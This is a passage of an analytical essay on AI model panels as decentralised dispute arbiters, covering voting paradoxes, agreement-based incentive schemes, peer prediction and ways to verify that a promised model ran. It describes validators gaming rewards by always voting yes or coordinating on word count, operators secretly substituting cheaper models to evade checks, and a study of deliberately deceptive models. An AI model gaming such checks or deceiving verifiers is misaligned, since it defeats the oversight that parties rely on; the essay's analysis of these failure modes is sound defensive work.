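Reading the validators' explanations wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared 18 models on 279 questions and found that their answers shared much of their meaning but differed in wording. Five explanations can therefore look independent while expressing largely the same opinion. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models' ratings of answers to open-ended questions matched human ratings less closely when the human raters disagreed with each other, which is when a dispute is most likely.

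GenLayer gives a hypothetical example in which three models answer a purely evaluative question, whether the Mona Lisa is the most beautiful painting in the world. One says yes because of the colours, another says yes because of the smile, and the third prefers Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The answer is yes by two votes to one if the contract's developer compares only the yes or no, but no two replies agree if the reasons must match too. The developer therefore helps decide whether there is a consensus by choosing what to compare.

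Two people can look at the same painting, mean the same thing by "beautiful" and still disagree, so neither a dictionary nor a study of what the parties meant will settle the question. A poll could establish what share of art historians or visitors to the Louvre would call the painting beautiful, but that is a fact about those people. Some philosophers believe there are facts about beauty. Even if they are right, there is no agreed way to check whether models judge beauty well enough for Condorcet's theorem to apply.

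### Reporting a spread instead of a verdict

A network could report how opinion is divided, and the contract could set out what to do with the result. If an estimated 60% of editors would print the article, the contract might pay the writer $300 of the $500. Alternatively, it could pay in full above 80%, refund the client below 20%, and refer anything in between to a person. The parties would learn how close the case was, and a small change of opinion would no longer determine who gets the whole $500.

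People don't always choose an option like "Unknown / 50-50" when they have it. In the last vote on Zelensky's suit, it received 0.02% of the voting power. UMA's voters had a financial reason to pick the answer they expected to win, so their votes are weak evidence of whether they thought the case was close.

It is harder to get a spread of answers that resembles the human one. The panel's own vote doesn't provide it, because models agree too much. Having each model estimate how people's opinions divide is better in principle. A researcher can either ask the model to state the percentages or calculate them from the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines how often these two methods disagree even about which answer is the most popular. It also cites earlier work in which describing the target group to the model, or giving it examples of the group's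 answers, narrowed the gap with real opinion but didn't close it.

*Beyond Averages* (2026) had models repeat a survey about shopping. Several were good at predicting which combinations of brand and promotion people would find more attractive, with correlations above 0.85. But when asked how much people would buy, no model reproduced the spread of human answers as well as a simple statistical baseline. A model might therefore rank ten articles in roughly the order editors would and still be badly wrong about how many editors would print the fifth.

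The estimates would need correcting against a sample of real editors. That is practical for a company with hundreds of similar contracts, but not for two strangers with a single article.

### When the majority contradicts itself

Even a panel whose members all judge sensibly can reach a set of conclusions that don't fit together. The writer in Lima files the article late on Friday evening, when it is already Saturday in Tokyo, so the panel has to interpret the deadline as well as judge the quality. The agreement requires payment if the article is both on time and publishable, and otherwise a refund. Three validators read the file:

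| Validator | On time? | Publishable? | Pay the writer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each validator's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. Two out of three validators think the article was on time and two think it was publishable, yet two would refuse to pay. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

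Whoever drafts the contract can decide the case by choosing what the validators vote on. If they vote only on payment, the client gets a refund. If they vote on each condition separately and ordinary code combines the results, the writer gets paid. On GenLayer, a contract could also require validators to match the leader on all three answers. Since no two rows in the table are the same, the panel would reject every proposal and the case would end as "undetermined".

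This needn't be rare. Suppose each of five validators has a 70% chance of accepting each condition, and all the judgements are independent. Separate votes on the conditions then lead to payment 70% of the time, while a single vote on payment does so only 48% of the time. The two methods therefore produce opposite verdicts from the same opinions 22% of the time. Models that make similar judgements would reach contradictory majorities less often.

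In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They looked for a voting rule that would:

- work for any combination of consistent individual opinions;
- give every voter the same influence;
- decide each statement only from the votes on that statement, using the same rule for all of them;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of group conclusions.

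They showed that no rule can do all of this when the statements include two separate conditions and the claim that both hold. For example, two of the three validators accept "on time", two accept "publishable", and two accept "the article does not meet both conditions". These statements have equal support, so a rule that treats voters and statements alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them all, because the article would then be late and unpublishable but still meet both conditions. Similar examples exist for larger panels, so using 11 or 23 validators does not generally solve the problem.

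If validators vote on each condition separately, the panel has a consistent set of reasons, but the result may be a payment that most validators oppose. If they vote only on whether to pay, the decision follows the majority's opinion, but the panel may have no coherent explanation to give the writer.

### Whatever a fair procedure yields

The parties may be willing to accept a verdict without a guarantee that it is right. They need a decision about where the money goes, neither trusts the other to make it, and further argument could soon cost more than $500. If both freely agreed beforehand to let a panel decide, the loser has a good reason to accept the result even if he thinks the panel was wrong.

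Arbitration works largely this way. Under the New York Convention, a court generally can't refuse to enforce an award just because the arbitrator misjudged the facts, but it can refuse if the losing party had no proper notice or no chance to present a case. By this standard, the majority's vote settles the matter rather than serving as evidence of an answer that existed beforehand, and the evidence that counts is about how the panel reached its decision.

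Proper notice for the $500 article would mean that the writer knew before signing that models would judge his work, what question they would answer and what material they would be given. Publishing the contract's code provides some of this information, but most writers can't read Python. The operators may also change their models after he signs, so he can't know exactly which ones will judge his work.

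If the client submits a list of alleged errors, a hearing should let the writer see it and answer it before the vote, not just upload evidence. He also needs enough time to appeal, and a 30-minute limit that expires while he is asleep is too short.

GenLayer records only the leader's reasons, which is a weakness because reasons let the losing party check whether the panel answered the question in the contract. The discursive dilemma makes this worse. Validator B may vote for a refund because the work was poor, and validator C because it was late, so a refund can win even though most of the panel rejects each reason. A writer who is owed an explanation would have a strong argument for separate votes on quality and lateness.

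Neutrality is the hardest of these to establish. Drawing validators at random prevents the client from picking friendly ones, but it doesn't remove a bias that most models share. If the bias towards companies that Patel and colleagues found also appears in disputes over freelance work, the company will have an advantage before every panel. One test is to run the same file twice, first with a large company as the client and then with a private individual, and see whether the verdict changes.

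Agreeing to use the panel also has to be a real choice. A writer who could have asked for a human editor has accepted the risk of a bad verdict much more clearly than one whose clients all require the panel. A fair procedure also has to take account of the work itself. Few writers would spend a week on an article if a coin toss decided whether they got paid, even though a coin toss is neutral, cheap and easy to explain in advance.

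## Can paying validators to agree make them judge honestly?

Reading an article carefully takes more work than guessing, and a client who sees only the votes can't tell whether the validators read it carefully or guessed. UMA and Kleros try to solve this by paying voters who side with the majority, an approach based on Schelling's idea of a focal point. *SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) applied that idea to figures such as the price of a currency or the temperature in Berlin. Participants commit to a figure in secret and reveal it later, and a program rewards those whose figures fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

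A voter who expects the others to report the true temperature does best to report it too. Buterin compares this to police questioning suspects in separate rooms. The suspects' stories will match if they all tell the truth, but to match on a lie they have to agree on it beforehand. The argument doesn't show that the other voters will tell the truth.

Buterin pointed out some weaknesses himself. Anyone with more than half of the votes can set the result. Voters with a financial stake in a price may also shift their figures slightly in their own favour, and others who expect this will shift theirs too. Scores for articles have a similar problem, because a validator who thinks a piece deserves 9 out of 10 but expects most others to give it 7 does best by reporting 7. Buterin's remedies are to round the figure or define it very precisely, for example as the last asking price on a named exchange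 at a named time, but "publishable" has no such precise definition.

### When always voting yes pays more

Suppose five validators vote on whether to pay for each of many articles, half of which deserve payment. Reading an article costs a validator 1 cent, and a validator who reads it votes correctly 80% of the time, with errors independent of the others'. Everyone who votes with the majority gets 20 cents. A validator's average profit per article is then:

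| | The other four read and vote honestly | The other four always vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and votes honestly | 15.3 cents | 9.0 cents |
| Always votes yes | 11.5 cents | 20.0 cents |

A validator earns more by judging honestly if the others do, as the Schelling argument predicts, but it earns more by always voting yes if the others do that. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that no validator gains by being the only one to change. The second is called an uninformative equilibrium, because the votes contain no information about the articles. It also pays more, because validators who read carefully sometimes disagree and lose their reward, which never happens when everyone votes yes.

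Honest voting can even stop being an equilibrium. If nine in ten articles deserve payment and everyone else votes honestly, a validator who always votes yes earns 17.9 cents, compared with 15.3 cents for one who reads the articles. Few validators would then be willing to identify the one article in ten that doesn't deserve payment.

The table shows only that the payments don't prevent this behaviour, and real voters may not adopt it. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) cites three experiments in which people paid under related rules reported truthfully, and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

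*On Public Decentralized Ledger Oracles via a Paired-Question Protocol*, by Merlini, Veira and colleagues at the University of Toronto, describes an oracle designed to make always voting yes unprofitable. Whoever wants an answer submits two opposite statements, such as "the Blue Jays won" and "the Blue Jays lost", and each voter receives a random statement. If the majorities give opposite answers to the two statements, voters in each majority earn a reward and the rest pay a penalty. If both statements get the same answer, no voter gains or loses anything, and the submitter forfeits a bond.

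Validators who always vote yes would now earn nothing, because both statements would be voted true. With a reward and a penalty of 20 cents each, the honest validators in the example would earn nearly 12 cents per vote before costs.

But voters who can tell which statement is the negative one can always accept "the article is publishable" and always reject "the article is not publishable", which earns each of them the full 20 cents without reading the article. Merlini and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that submitters can often word the statements so that voters can't guess. That works for baseball games, where either team could be the subject of the sentence. It is much harder for judgements of quality, since any language model will recognise which statement is favourable to the writer. Also, if cautious models reject both statements about a borderline article, the client loses the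 bond.

The Toronto researchers also define a "correct" result as the opinion that most voters privately hold, so even when the scheme works, it only shows what most voters think. They estimate that when opinion is split 60 to 40, the scheme needs at least 80 voters to identify the majority opinion 95% of the time. With five voters, it would be right 68% of the time.

### Scoring a vote as a prediction

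Economists have looked for payments that reward information instead of agreement alone. The approach is called peer prediction, after a 2005 paper by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser. Their method converts each person's report into a forecast of what someone else will report, and pays the person according to how accurate that forecast is.

*Truthful Decentralized Blockchain Oracles*, by Cai, Irtija and colleagues, gives an example whose numbers can be applied to articles. Suppose good and bad articles are equally common, and that 75% of validators who read a good one would call it publishable, compared with 25% of those who read a bad one. A validator who likes an article can infer a 75% chance that it is good. The chance that another validator also likes it is therefore 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. If the first validator dislikes the article, the chance that another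 likes it is 37.5%.

When a validator votes yes, the system enters a forecast of 62.5% on the validator's behalf, and when a validator votes no, it enters 37.5%. It then compares the forecast, q, with another validator's vote, using a standard formula:

- if the other validator votes yes, the score is 2q − q²;
- if the other validator votes no, the score is 1 − q².

This formula gives the highest average score to people who forecast what they really believe. If the other validators are honest, a validator who likes the article scores 0.766 on average by voting yes and 0.703 by voting no.

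The method makes strong assumptions. It requires the distribution of opinions to be known to the network in advance, every validator to believe in that same distribution, and no validator to have other information about how the rest will vote. The uninformative equilibrium also remains. If every validator votes yes regardless of its own judgment, each scores 0.859, which is more than honest validators score.

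### Asking voters what others will say

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a way to do without the network's advance knowledge, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each voter gives an opinion and also predicts what share of the others will give each opinion. The main part of the score for an answer is

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than people predicted.

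With the same two kinds of article, 75% of validators like a good one. Those who like it predict that 62.5% of validators will, and the others predict 37.5%, so the geometric average of the predictions is 55%. "Publishable" is therefore more common than predicted and scores ln(0.75 ÷ 0.55), or +0.31, while "unpublishable" scores −0.53. For a bad article, the two scores are reversed. A validator who likes an article, without knowing which kind it is, averages +0.10 for answering "publishable" and −0.32 for answering "unpublishable".

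If everyone votes yes and predicts that everyone will, this part of the score is zero, so always voting yes no longer beats honesty. Another part rewards accurate predictions and must not be weighted too heavily. But voters still need to start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. The original proof also assumes an unlimited number of voters, though a later "robust" version works with as few as three.

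Cai and colleagues built an oracle on similar principles. They worried that paying voters for matching the majority causes herding, where a voter who expects to be in the minority votes against his own opinion. In their design, each voter gives an opinion and a prediction of other voters' opinions. One part of the score measures how well the prediction fits a randomly chosen voter's opinion, using the formula above. The other part measures how close the prediction is to those of voters who gave the same opinion. The highest scorers share the reward even if they were in the minority, but the majority still decides the verdict.

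They proved that honesty gives the best expected score if everyone else is honest. The advantage depends heavily on how divided opinion is, as these calculations from their formula and their three examples show:

| Share voting yes on a bad and a good article | Honest score | Best score after lying about the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 1.852 | 1.648 |
| 25% and 75% | 1.766 | 1.734 |
| 45% and 55% | 1.75003 | 1.74998 |

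In the last row, a validator gains only 0.00005 of a point by judging honestly, which is too little to justify reading the first paragraph. Cases like this are the most likely to end in a dispute.

Cai and colleagues also tested lazy voters and found that honesty beat lying as long as some voters were not lazy. But their lazy voters always predicted a fifty-fifty split, so the test didn't cover lazy voters who all vote yes and predict a 100% yes vote. If everybody does this, each gets the highest possible score, 2. The design uses the same paired statements to prevent this, so it has the same weakness when voters can tell which statement is negative.

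### The surprisingly popular answer

Predictions can change the verdict as well as the payments. Suppose 40% of editors recognise that the wind article copies an obscure trade journal, and 60% think it is original. Those who spotted the copying expect few others to have noticed, and the rest don't suspect it, so on average the editors predict that 15% will say "copied". Under a rule that Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, the group should choose "copied" because it is surprisingly popular, with 40% choosing it instead of the predicted 15%. The rule is useful when a minority knows something and knows that most people don't.

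Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tested whether the surprisingly popular rule helps with language models. They calculated from earlier answers how often one model gives a certain answer when another does, and used these rates instead of asking the models for predictions. In a simulation with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the rule was right 79.9% of the time and majority voting 85.1%. They also proved that, if the models' errors are independent and each model does at least as well as guessing, the rule gives the right answer a smaller average lead than majority voting does.

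The rule helps when a crowd is wrong in a way that an informed minority can foresee. The simulation had no such minority, and an unexpectedly popular answer was usually a mistake.

Ai and colleagues then reversed the rule by calculating the votes to expect if each model had given a different answer. This raised accuracy in the simulation to 90.5%, about the same as the best single model's. The gains were smaller with four real models. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.3% on questions about which of two AI-written answers was better, and from 89.3% to 90.0% on a general knowledge test.

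They also looked at 13,886 knowledge questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong answer. The majority was right on 17.2% of these, the reversed rule on 18.7%, and their best method, which estimates each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, on 24.8%. Patterns of agreement can help identify a weak model, but they usually don't recover the right answer when several models make the same mistake.

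### Paying only for agreement above chance

A different repair uses many questions at once. If two validators each vote yes on 90% of articles, they will agree 82% of the time by luck, so a fair payment should subtract that. One version, by Victor Shnayder and colleagues, pays

1 if the two validators agree, otherwise 0, minus Σ F₁(s) × F₂(s),

where F₁(s) and F₂(s) are how often each validator gives answer s on other questions. Two validators who always vote yes agree 100% of the time, but their chance level is also 100%, so they earn nothing. The careful readers in the first example agree with each other 68% of the time, against a chance level of 50%, and earn 0.18 on average.

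The rule needs a batch of similar questions and assumes that validators use the same strategy on all of them, but it requires no predictions or prior knowledge of opinions. A company that commissions hundreds of articles could supply a batch, while two strangers with one article could use the rule only if the network pooled their case with other people's.

*Upshot One* (Emmons and Peluso, 2020), a draft white paper for the company Upshot, proposed an oracle based on a more refined rule by Yuqing Kong. At least three validators answer the same set of similar questions. The set must contain at least twice as many questions as there are possible answers, so yes-or-no questions require at least four. Kong's rule splits the set into two halves. In each half, the program counts how often two validators both said yes (a), only the first said yes (b), only the second said yes (c), or both said no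 (d), and calculates ad − bc. The payment depends on the product of the two results.

If two validators both accept one article and reject the other in each half, the result is 1 × 1 = 1. If either of them votes yes every time, the result is always 0. Emmons and Peluso say that this makes truth-telling a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. That is true of reporting an opinion a validator already has, but not of making the effort to form one. If everyone else always votes yes, a validator who reads carefully also earns 0 and has spent a cent on reading.

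Upshot planned to ask its validators which questions were similar enough to score together, and to draw panels of three validators at random, weighted by stake. If people still disagreed about a result, the network's token could split into competing versions, one for each answer, and each application would choose which to follow. This may work for a public argument about history, but somebody still has to decide which version releases the $500. The white paper's security analysis also assumes that the payment rule leads everyone except the attacker to report truthfully.

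### Agreeing about the wrong thing

All these rules assume that a validator learns one relevant thing about each article, namely whether it seems good. Gao and colleagues, writing about students who grade each other's essays, argue that this is unrealistic. Every student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. If they all grade by length, they will agree far more often than if they had read the essays.

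Suppose half of the articles are over 1,500 words, and validators accept those and reject the rest. They vote yes half the time, so their votes don't look lazy. They also agree every time, while chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so they earn 0.50 under Shnayder's rule, compared with 0.18 for careful readers. Upshot's rule would reward the word-counters too, because each validator's answers perfectly predict the others'.

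Gao and colleagues proved a general version, which covers any payment rule that relies only on voters' reports and works without advance knowledge of how opinions are distributed. If honest evaluation takes effort, then for every such rule there are situations in which all voters would be better off coordinating on a signal that is easy to observe, such as word count. This is because the payments depend only on the pattern of the reports. If word counts and honest opinions produce the same pattern, voters who count words earn the same amount without the effort of honest evaluation.

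The theorem shows that such situations exist for every rule, but not that they are typical. Validators would still need to choose the same shortcut. People who can't communicate may find that difficult, and some will read the article anyway out of professional pride.

### When the voters are models

Operators of AI validators who want to match the majority can take a shortcut by running whichever inexpensive model most others are likely to run. They don't have to agree on a model beforehand. They also don't have to lie, because each operator reports exactly what the model answered, and the rule treats that as an honest opinion.

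The models' shared training also helps. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that on dilemmas that divided people about evenly, 83% of models from different families gave the same advice. At that level of agreement, an operator running one typical model would be in the majority of a five-member panel about 84% of the time, compared with 81% for the careful readers in the first example. Paying for agreement would reward this operator well, even though the models' shared preference on these questions has little to do with what people think.

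The incentive also discourages operators from using better models. Suppose one operator pays more for a model that detects that an article's central statistic is ten years out of date, while the other four validators run a cheap model that misses it. The first operator loses the reward because its answer differs from the others. Multi-task rules don't solve this, because the cheap models vary their answers from article to article and agree with each other far more often than they would by chance. Asking validators to predict each other's answers might help in principle, if the better model can predict that the others will miss the mistake, but the scores also depend on the others making sensible predictions.

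On GenLayer, the leader's proposal would be an even easier signal to follow, because all the validators see it before they vote. But GenLayer's slashing rules don't punish minority votes, so the danger is greatest in networks that do pay for agreement.

### Peer prediction tested on language models

The best recent evidence in favour of peer prediction comes from training and testing models, not from running an oracle. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had several models answer a question at length, with their reasoning. Another model, called the expert, then estimated how likely it was that one participant, the target, would write the answer it did. It made the estimate once without help and once after reading an answer by another participant, the source. The source's score is

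log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If reading the source's answer doubles the estimated probability, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The idea is that a true and informative answer, unlike a misleading one, helps predict what others will say, including their mistakes.

The researchers made a model with 8 billion parameters less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert used for the scores had only 135 million parameters, yet this method worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion. A weak model can apparently detect whether one answer helps to predict another, even if it can't judge whether either is right.

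The method did much better in some subjects than in others. Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with actual accuracy across subjects and models:

| Subject area | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| All science and technology | 0.66 |
| Everything else | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Judging an article is probably closest to the humanities, where the scores were almost unrelated to accuracy. The researchers suggest that participants in science start from more similar beliefs, as the theory requires. Even the humanities questions had answer keys, which disputes over quality usually lack.

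Results for single answers were also weaker than the averages suggest. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered the same questions, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of them, depending on which models were the participants and the expert. Such scores may be good enough to train a model on thousands of answers, but they would be a poor way to decide a validator's pay for a single case.

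Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceptive participants in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when only one participant was deceptive, but deceptive participants scored higher when there were two or three of them. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The proofs don't cover collusion between participants, which Qiu and colleagues describe as an open problem.

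These participants were deceptive because of their prompts or training. The experiments didn't test what happens when operators all choose the same cheap model, which is a more likely problem for an oracle. An oracle would also need someone to choose and run the expert, and everyone else would have to trust them or check their work.

### Checking some answers instead

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler approach. A trusted person, such as a teaching assistant, also judges a random share of the cases, and voters earn a reward for matching that judgement. For all other cases they get a flat fee, whatever they say. A voter's pay then doesn't depend on what other voters do.

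The necessary share of checks is easy to calculate. Reading is worthwhile if the expected gain on checked cases exceeds its cost:

share of cases checked > cost of reading ÷ (reward × gain in accuracy).

Suppose reading costs a validator 1 cent, a match with the trusted answer pays 20 cents, and careful readers match it 80% of the time while validators who only count words match it 60% of the time. The network has to check at least 1 ÷ (20 × 0.2), or 25%, of cases to cover the cost of reading. If a match paid a dollar, it would have to check only 5%.

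Paying for agreement on the unchecked cases increases the need for checks. If those cases pay 20 cents for voting with the majority, word-counters collect the full amount every time, and a validator who starts reading will often lose it. In this example, the network would have to check 61% of cases before honest validators earned more as a group than word-counters do, and 77% before a single validator gained by switching from counting words to reading. Gao and colleagues proved that, under fairly natural conditions, adding any of the peer-prediction rules from 12 published papers never reduces the number of checks needed. They also report that the simpler system, without such rules, worked well during the three years they used it in a large university class.

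The same argument applies to AI validators, except that the operator spends money on a better model instead of effort on reading. An operator will pay for the better model only if it matches the trusted answers more often than the cheaper one does. If it doesn't, no amount of checking will make it worth buying, but the client has no reason to want it either.

For the $500 article, the trusted answers would be an editor's opinions, so validators would have a reason to predict that editor's judgement as well as they could. The client and the writer would both need to know who the editor was before they signed.

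## What can be verified about a judgement that has no answer key?

If an editor checks only a quarter of the cases, the $500 article may not be among them. The client and the writer would then see only a verdict, such as four votes to one for a refund. An operator may have promised a strong model but run a cheaper one, or given the model only half of the article. The models may have chosen a refund only because the client's complaint came before the writer's reply, or they may have read everything properly and still misjudged a good article.

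These are failures of execution, stability and correctness, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Execution: the promised model ran on the promised input | Secure hardware, cryptographic proofs, exact reruns, spot checks |
| Stability: irrelevant details didn't change the verdict | Repeated runs, reversed party order, rewording, swapped names |
| Correctness: the verdict is right | Hidden questions with known answers, comparison with qualified people, reversals on appeal |

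### Showing that the promised model ran

Operators have a reason to cheat because smaller models cost less to run. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, in which 11 gave answers that did not statistically match the published model. But nobody can check whether an operator ran the right model unless somebody promised a particular one. If GenLayer's operators choose their own models, as blocmates reports, the writer has no such promise to check.

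One solution is secure hardware, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to alter. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software and data inside it and signs it with a secret key. A smart contract can check the signature with little computation. Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, cite a slowdown of up to a factor of two. They also note that a server could keep the right model in secure hardware and answer requests with another. Allen and colleagues describe a design that would prevent this by having the hardware sign the result.

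The parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this means trusting the manufacturer's keys and built-in software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from its physical behaviour. Only certain chips offer the feature.

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the manufacturer. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that prevents anyone from changing the model's weights (its parameters) later. The operator then expresses the whole run as equations over whole numbers and proves that they all hold. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the central technique, sumcheck. A language model mostly multiplies matrices, and every entry in the result is a sum. Sumcheck shows that a huge sum is right without making the checker add it up.

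Suppose one row contains 3 and 5, and another contains 2 and 7. The total is 17, but the operator claims 18.

1. The checker asks for a straight line that gives the first row's total at X = 0 and the second row's at X = 1. The true line is 8 + X. To support the false claim, the operator has to send a different one, such as 8 + 2X, which gives 8 and 10.
2. The checker picks a random X, say 1,000. The false line gives 2,008 and the true one 1,008.
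3. The operator must now show that a blend of the two rows, with weights 1 − X and X, adds up to 2,008. It really adds up to 1,008, so the operator has to lie again.

Two different lines cross at most once, so the lie goes undetected in a round only if the checker happens to pick the point where they cross. Each round halves the number of terms, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. At the end, the checker compares a single value with the commitment.

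These proofs have become much faster to produce. zkLLM, an earlier system, took almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a run of a 32-billion-parameter open model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. The run covered 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for a brief and a fairly long article. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and cost about 6.4 cents. Proofs from five validators would therefore cost about 32 cents, well above the few cents Castellana expects a verdict to cost but far below $500.

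Sable's proof has other drawbacks. It is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on an ordinary processor, far too much for a smart contract. Solberg plans to compress it by proving that the check succeeded, but that part is unfinished. The proof also covers a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary models use rounded decimals that don't behave identically on every machine. The parties would have to accept this converted model as their judge. On a sample of text, the original and converted versions of the 32-billion-parameter model ranked the same next token first at 86.3% of positions. Two newer models lost less than two points on standard knowledge and maths tests after the same conversion.

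Sable reveals some information about the weights, so it suits only open models, whose weights anyone can download. Solberg reports that FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights and can handle a model with 400 billion parameters. But by default it proves only that one token was the model's most likely output given the preceding text. The proof might cover the word "refund", but an operator, rather than the model, could have written the reasoning before it.

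Checking only a small part of the run is much faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to every intermediate value, and the checker follows one random path from the output back to the input. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. According to Allen and colleagues, this works well against an operator who ran a different model, but security against one who invents the intermediate values remains an open problem.

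### Repeating the run

Gensyn's approach lets other people rerun the model and compare the output. Rounding makes this difficult on ordinary hardware because the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. Graphics chips add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and the resulting small differences can grow until the model outputs a different word.

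Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment (REE) fixes the order of additions and the rounding method so that all supported chips give exactly the same output. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, says it works with more than 40 open models. Gensyn's *Internals* gives a maximum model size of 72 billion parameters and says that standard software is faster.

Each run produces a receipt that ties the output to the model, prompt and settings. Anyone can check that nobody has tampered with the receipt, but that doesn't show that the output is genuine. Showing that requires running the model again, which takes roughly as much compute as the original run.

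Gensyn's *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)* lists some practical limits. Receipts from older versions may not reproduce on the current one, which matters if a writer challenges a verdict months later. Parts of the software are proprietary. If the model used a web search, the application must save the exact results and supply them again for the rerun. The rerun then shows what the model does with that text, but not that the web page contained it.

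Two people who rerun the model may still report different outputs if one of them is lying. *Verde* (2025), by researchers at Gensyn and elsewhere, describes how a referee can settle the dispute without repeating the whole calculation. Allen and colleagues explain the general method, in which both sides commit to a record of their calculation. The referee compares the records at the midpoint to find which half contains the first difference, then repeats this within that half until one step is left. For a billion steps, this takes about 30 comparisons, and the referee then recalculates only the disputed step. In Verde, that step can be a large matrix multiplication, which requires too much computation for a smart contract, so the referee has to be a more powerful machine. The method also depends on at least one honest person rerunning the model and objecting to a false result.

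In the filing that Blockworks published, Gensyn claims that REE turns AI judgement into something a smart contract can rely on. A contract can rely on the output having come from the named model. But because reruns are exact, five honest validators who run the same model with the same settings must agree. Their unanimous vote shows that they ran the model properly, but it still gives only one model's opinion of the article.

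### Spot checks by other validators

A network can also rerun only a sample of cases. *DiFR* (2025) does this on a trusted copy of the model, using a method that tolerates small numerical differences and requires no changes to the operator's software. Sampling works best against habitual cheating. If an operator uses the wrong model in 20% of cases, 50 random checks will almost certainly include one of them. If the operator does it in 1% of cases, the chance is 39%. An operator who cheats only once, in a case worth a lot of money, will probably not be caught.

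Yuan and colleagues tested a check that needs no trusted copy. They work on Gaia, a network whose members run open models on their own computers. They asked three small models 20 factual questions, 25 times each, and converted the answers into points, with similar answers close together. The average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the largest spread within one model's answers, so the models were easy to tell apart. But the experiment didn't include an operator trying to avoid detection or a compressed copy of the right model.

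Gaia's check also works only if most operators are honest, because it flags operators that differ from the majority. If most of them switched to the same cheap model, the check would flag any operator who kept the promised one.

### Models behind an API

Most of these methods fail when a validator sends the article to a commercial model such as Claude or GPT through an API, the connection a company provides for outside software. Song explains that a rerun requires the weights, the complete prompt and the random numbers used in the run, and that the company keeps at least some of these private. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) finds that many auditing methods assume access that commercial services don't give.

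An operator might still be able to prove that a reply came unaltered from the company's server, much as Oraclize did for web data. This would catch an operator who substituted a cheaper model, but not a company that did the same.

Song proposes a system in which the company proves randomly chosen parts of each run without revealing its weights. The system is still a research prototype, and the company would have to agree to take part. It is better suited to detecting large savings by the company than small changes. At the default settings, almost half of the generated tokens can break the rules without the run being rejected. In a reply with 300 tokens of reasoning and a one-word verdict, changing the verdict affects only about 0.3% of the tokens, far below that limit, and Song states that the system isn't guaranteed to catch such changes.

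Even perfect proof that the promised model ran would not remove any bias in it. If that model favours companies over freelancers, as Patel and colleagues' preliminary results suggest, the proof confirms only that the model the writer agreed to ruled against him. Ortega and colleagues make a similar point about their own product, writing that "a receipt is not a lie detector."

### Does the verdict stay the same?

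Stability is easier to test, because testers don't need the models' weights or the right answer. They change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes. The parties first have to agree on what shouldn't matter. The writer's name is an obvious example, but replacing "national magazine" with "company newsletter" in the brief changes the question being judged.

The simplest test is to run the model again without changing anything. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines the flip rate as 1 minus the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. If the verdict is "refund" in seven runs out of ten and "pay" in the other three, the flip rate is 0.3. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judges ten times each with the model version fixed and the randomness setting at zero, and some verdicts still changed. The same side won the overall comparison in every run, so the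 instability matters less for someone ranking AI systems across many questions than for a writer with a single article.

A service that stores its replies will look perfectly stable when asked the same question again, because it returns the saved answer. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which evaluated 21 judge models, turned such storage off for this reason. Repeating a question is also uninformative on Gensyn, because its reruns are exact. If a model gives "refund" a probability of 51% and "pay" 49%, and always picks the likelier word, it will return "refund" every time, and the parties would not learn from the repeats how close the case was.

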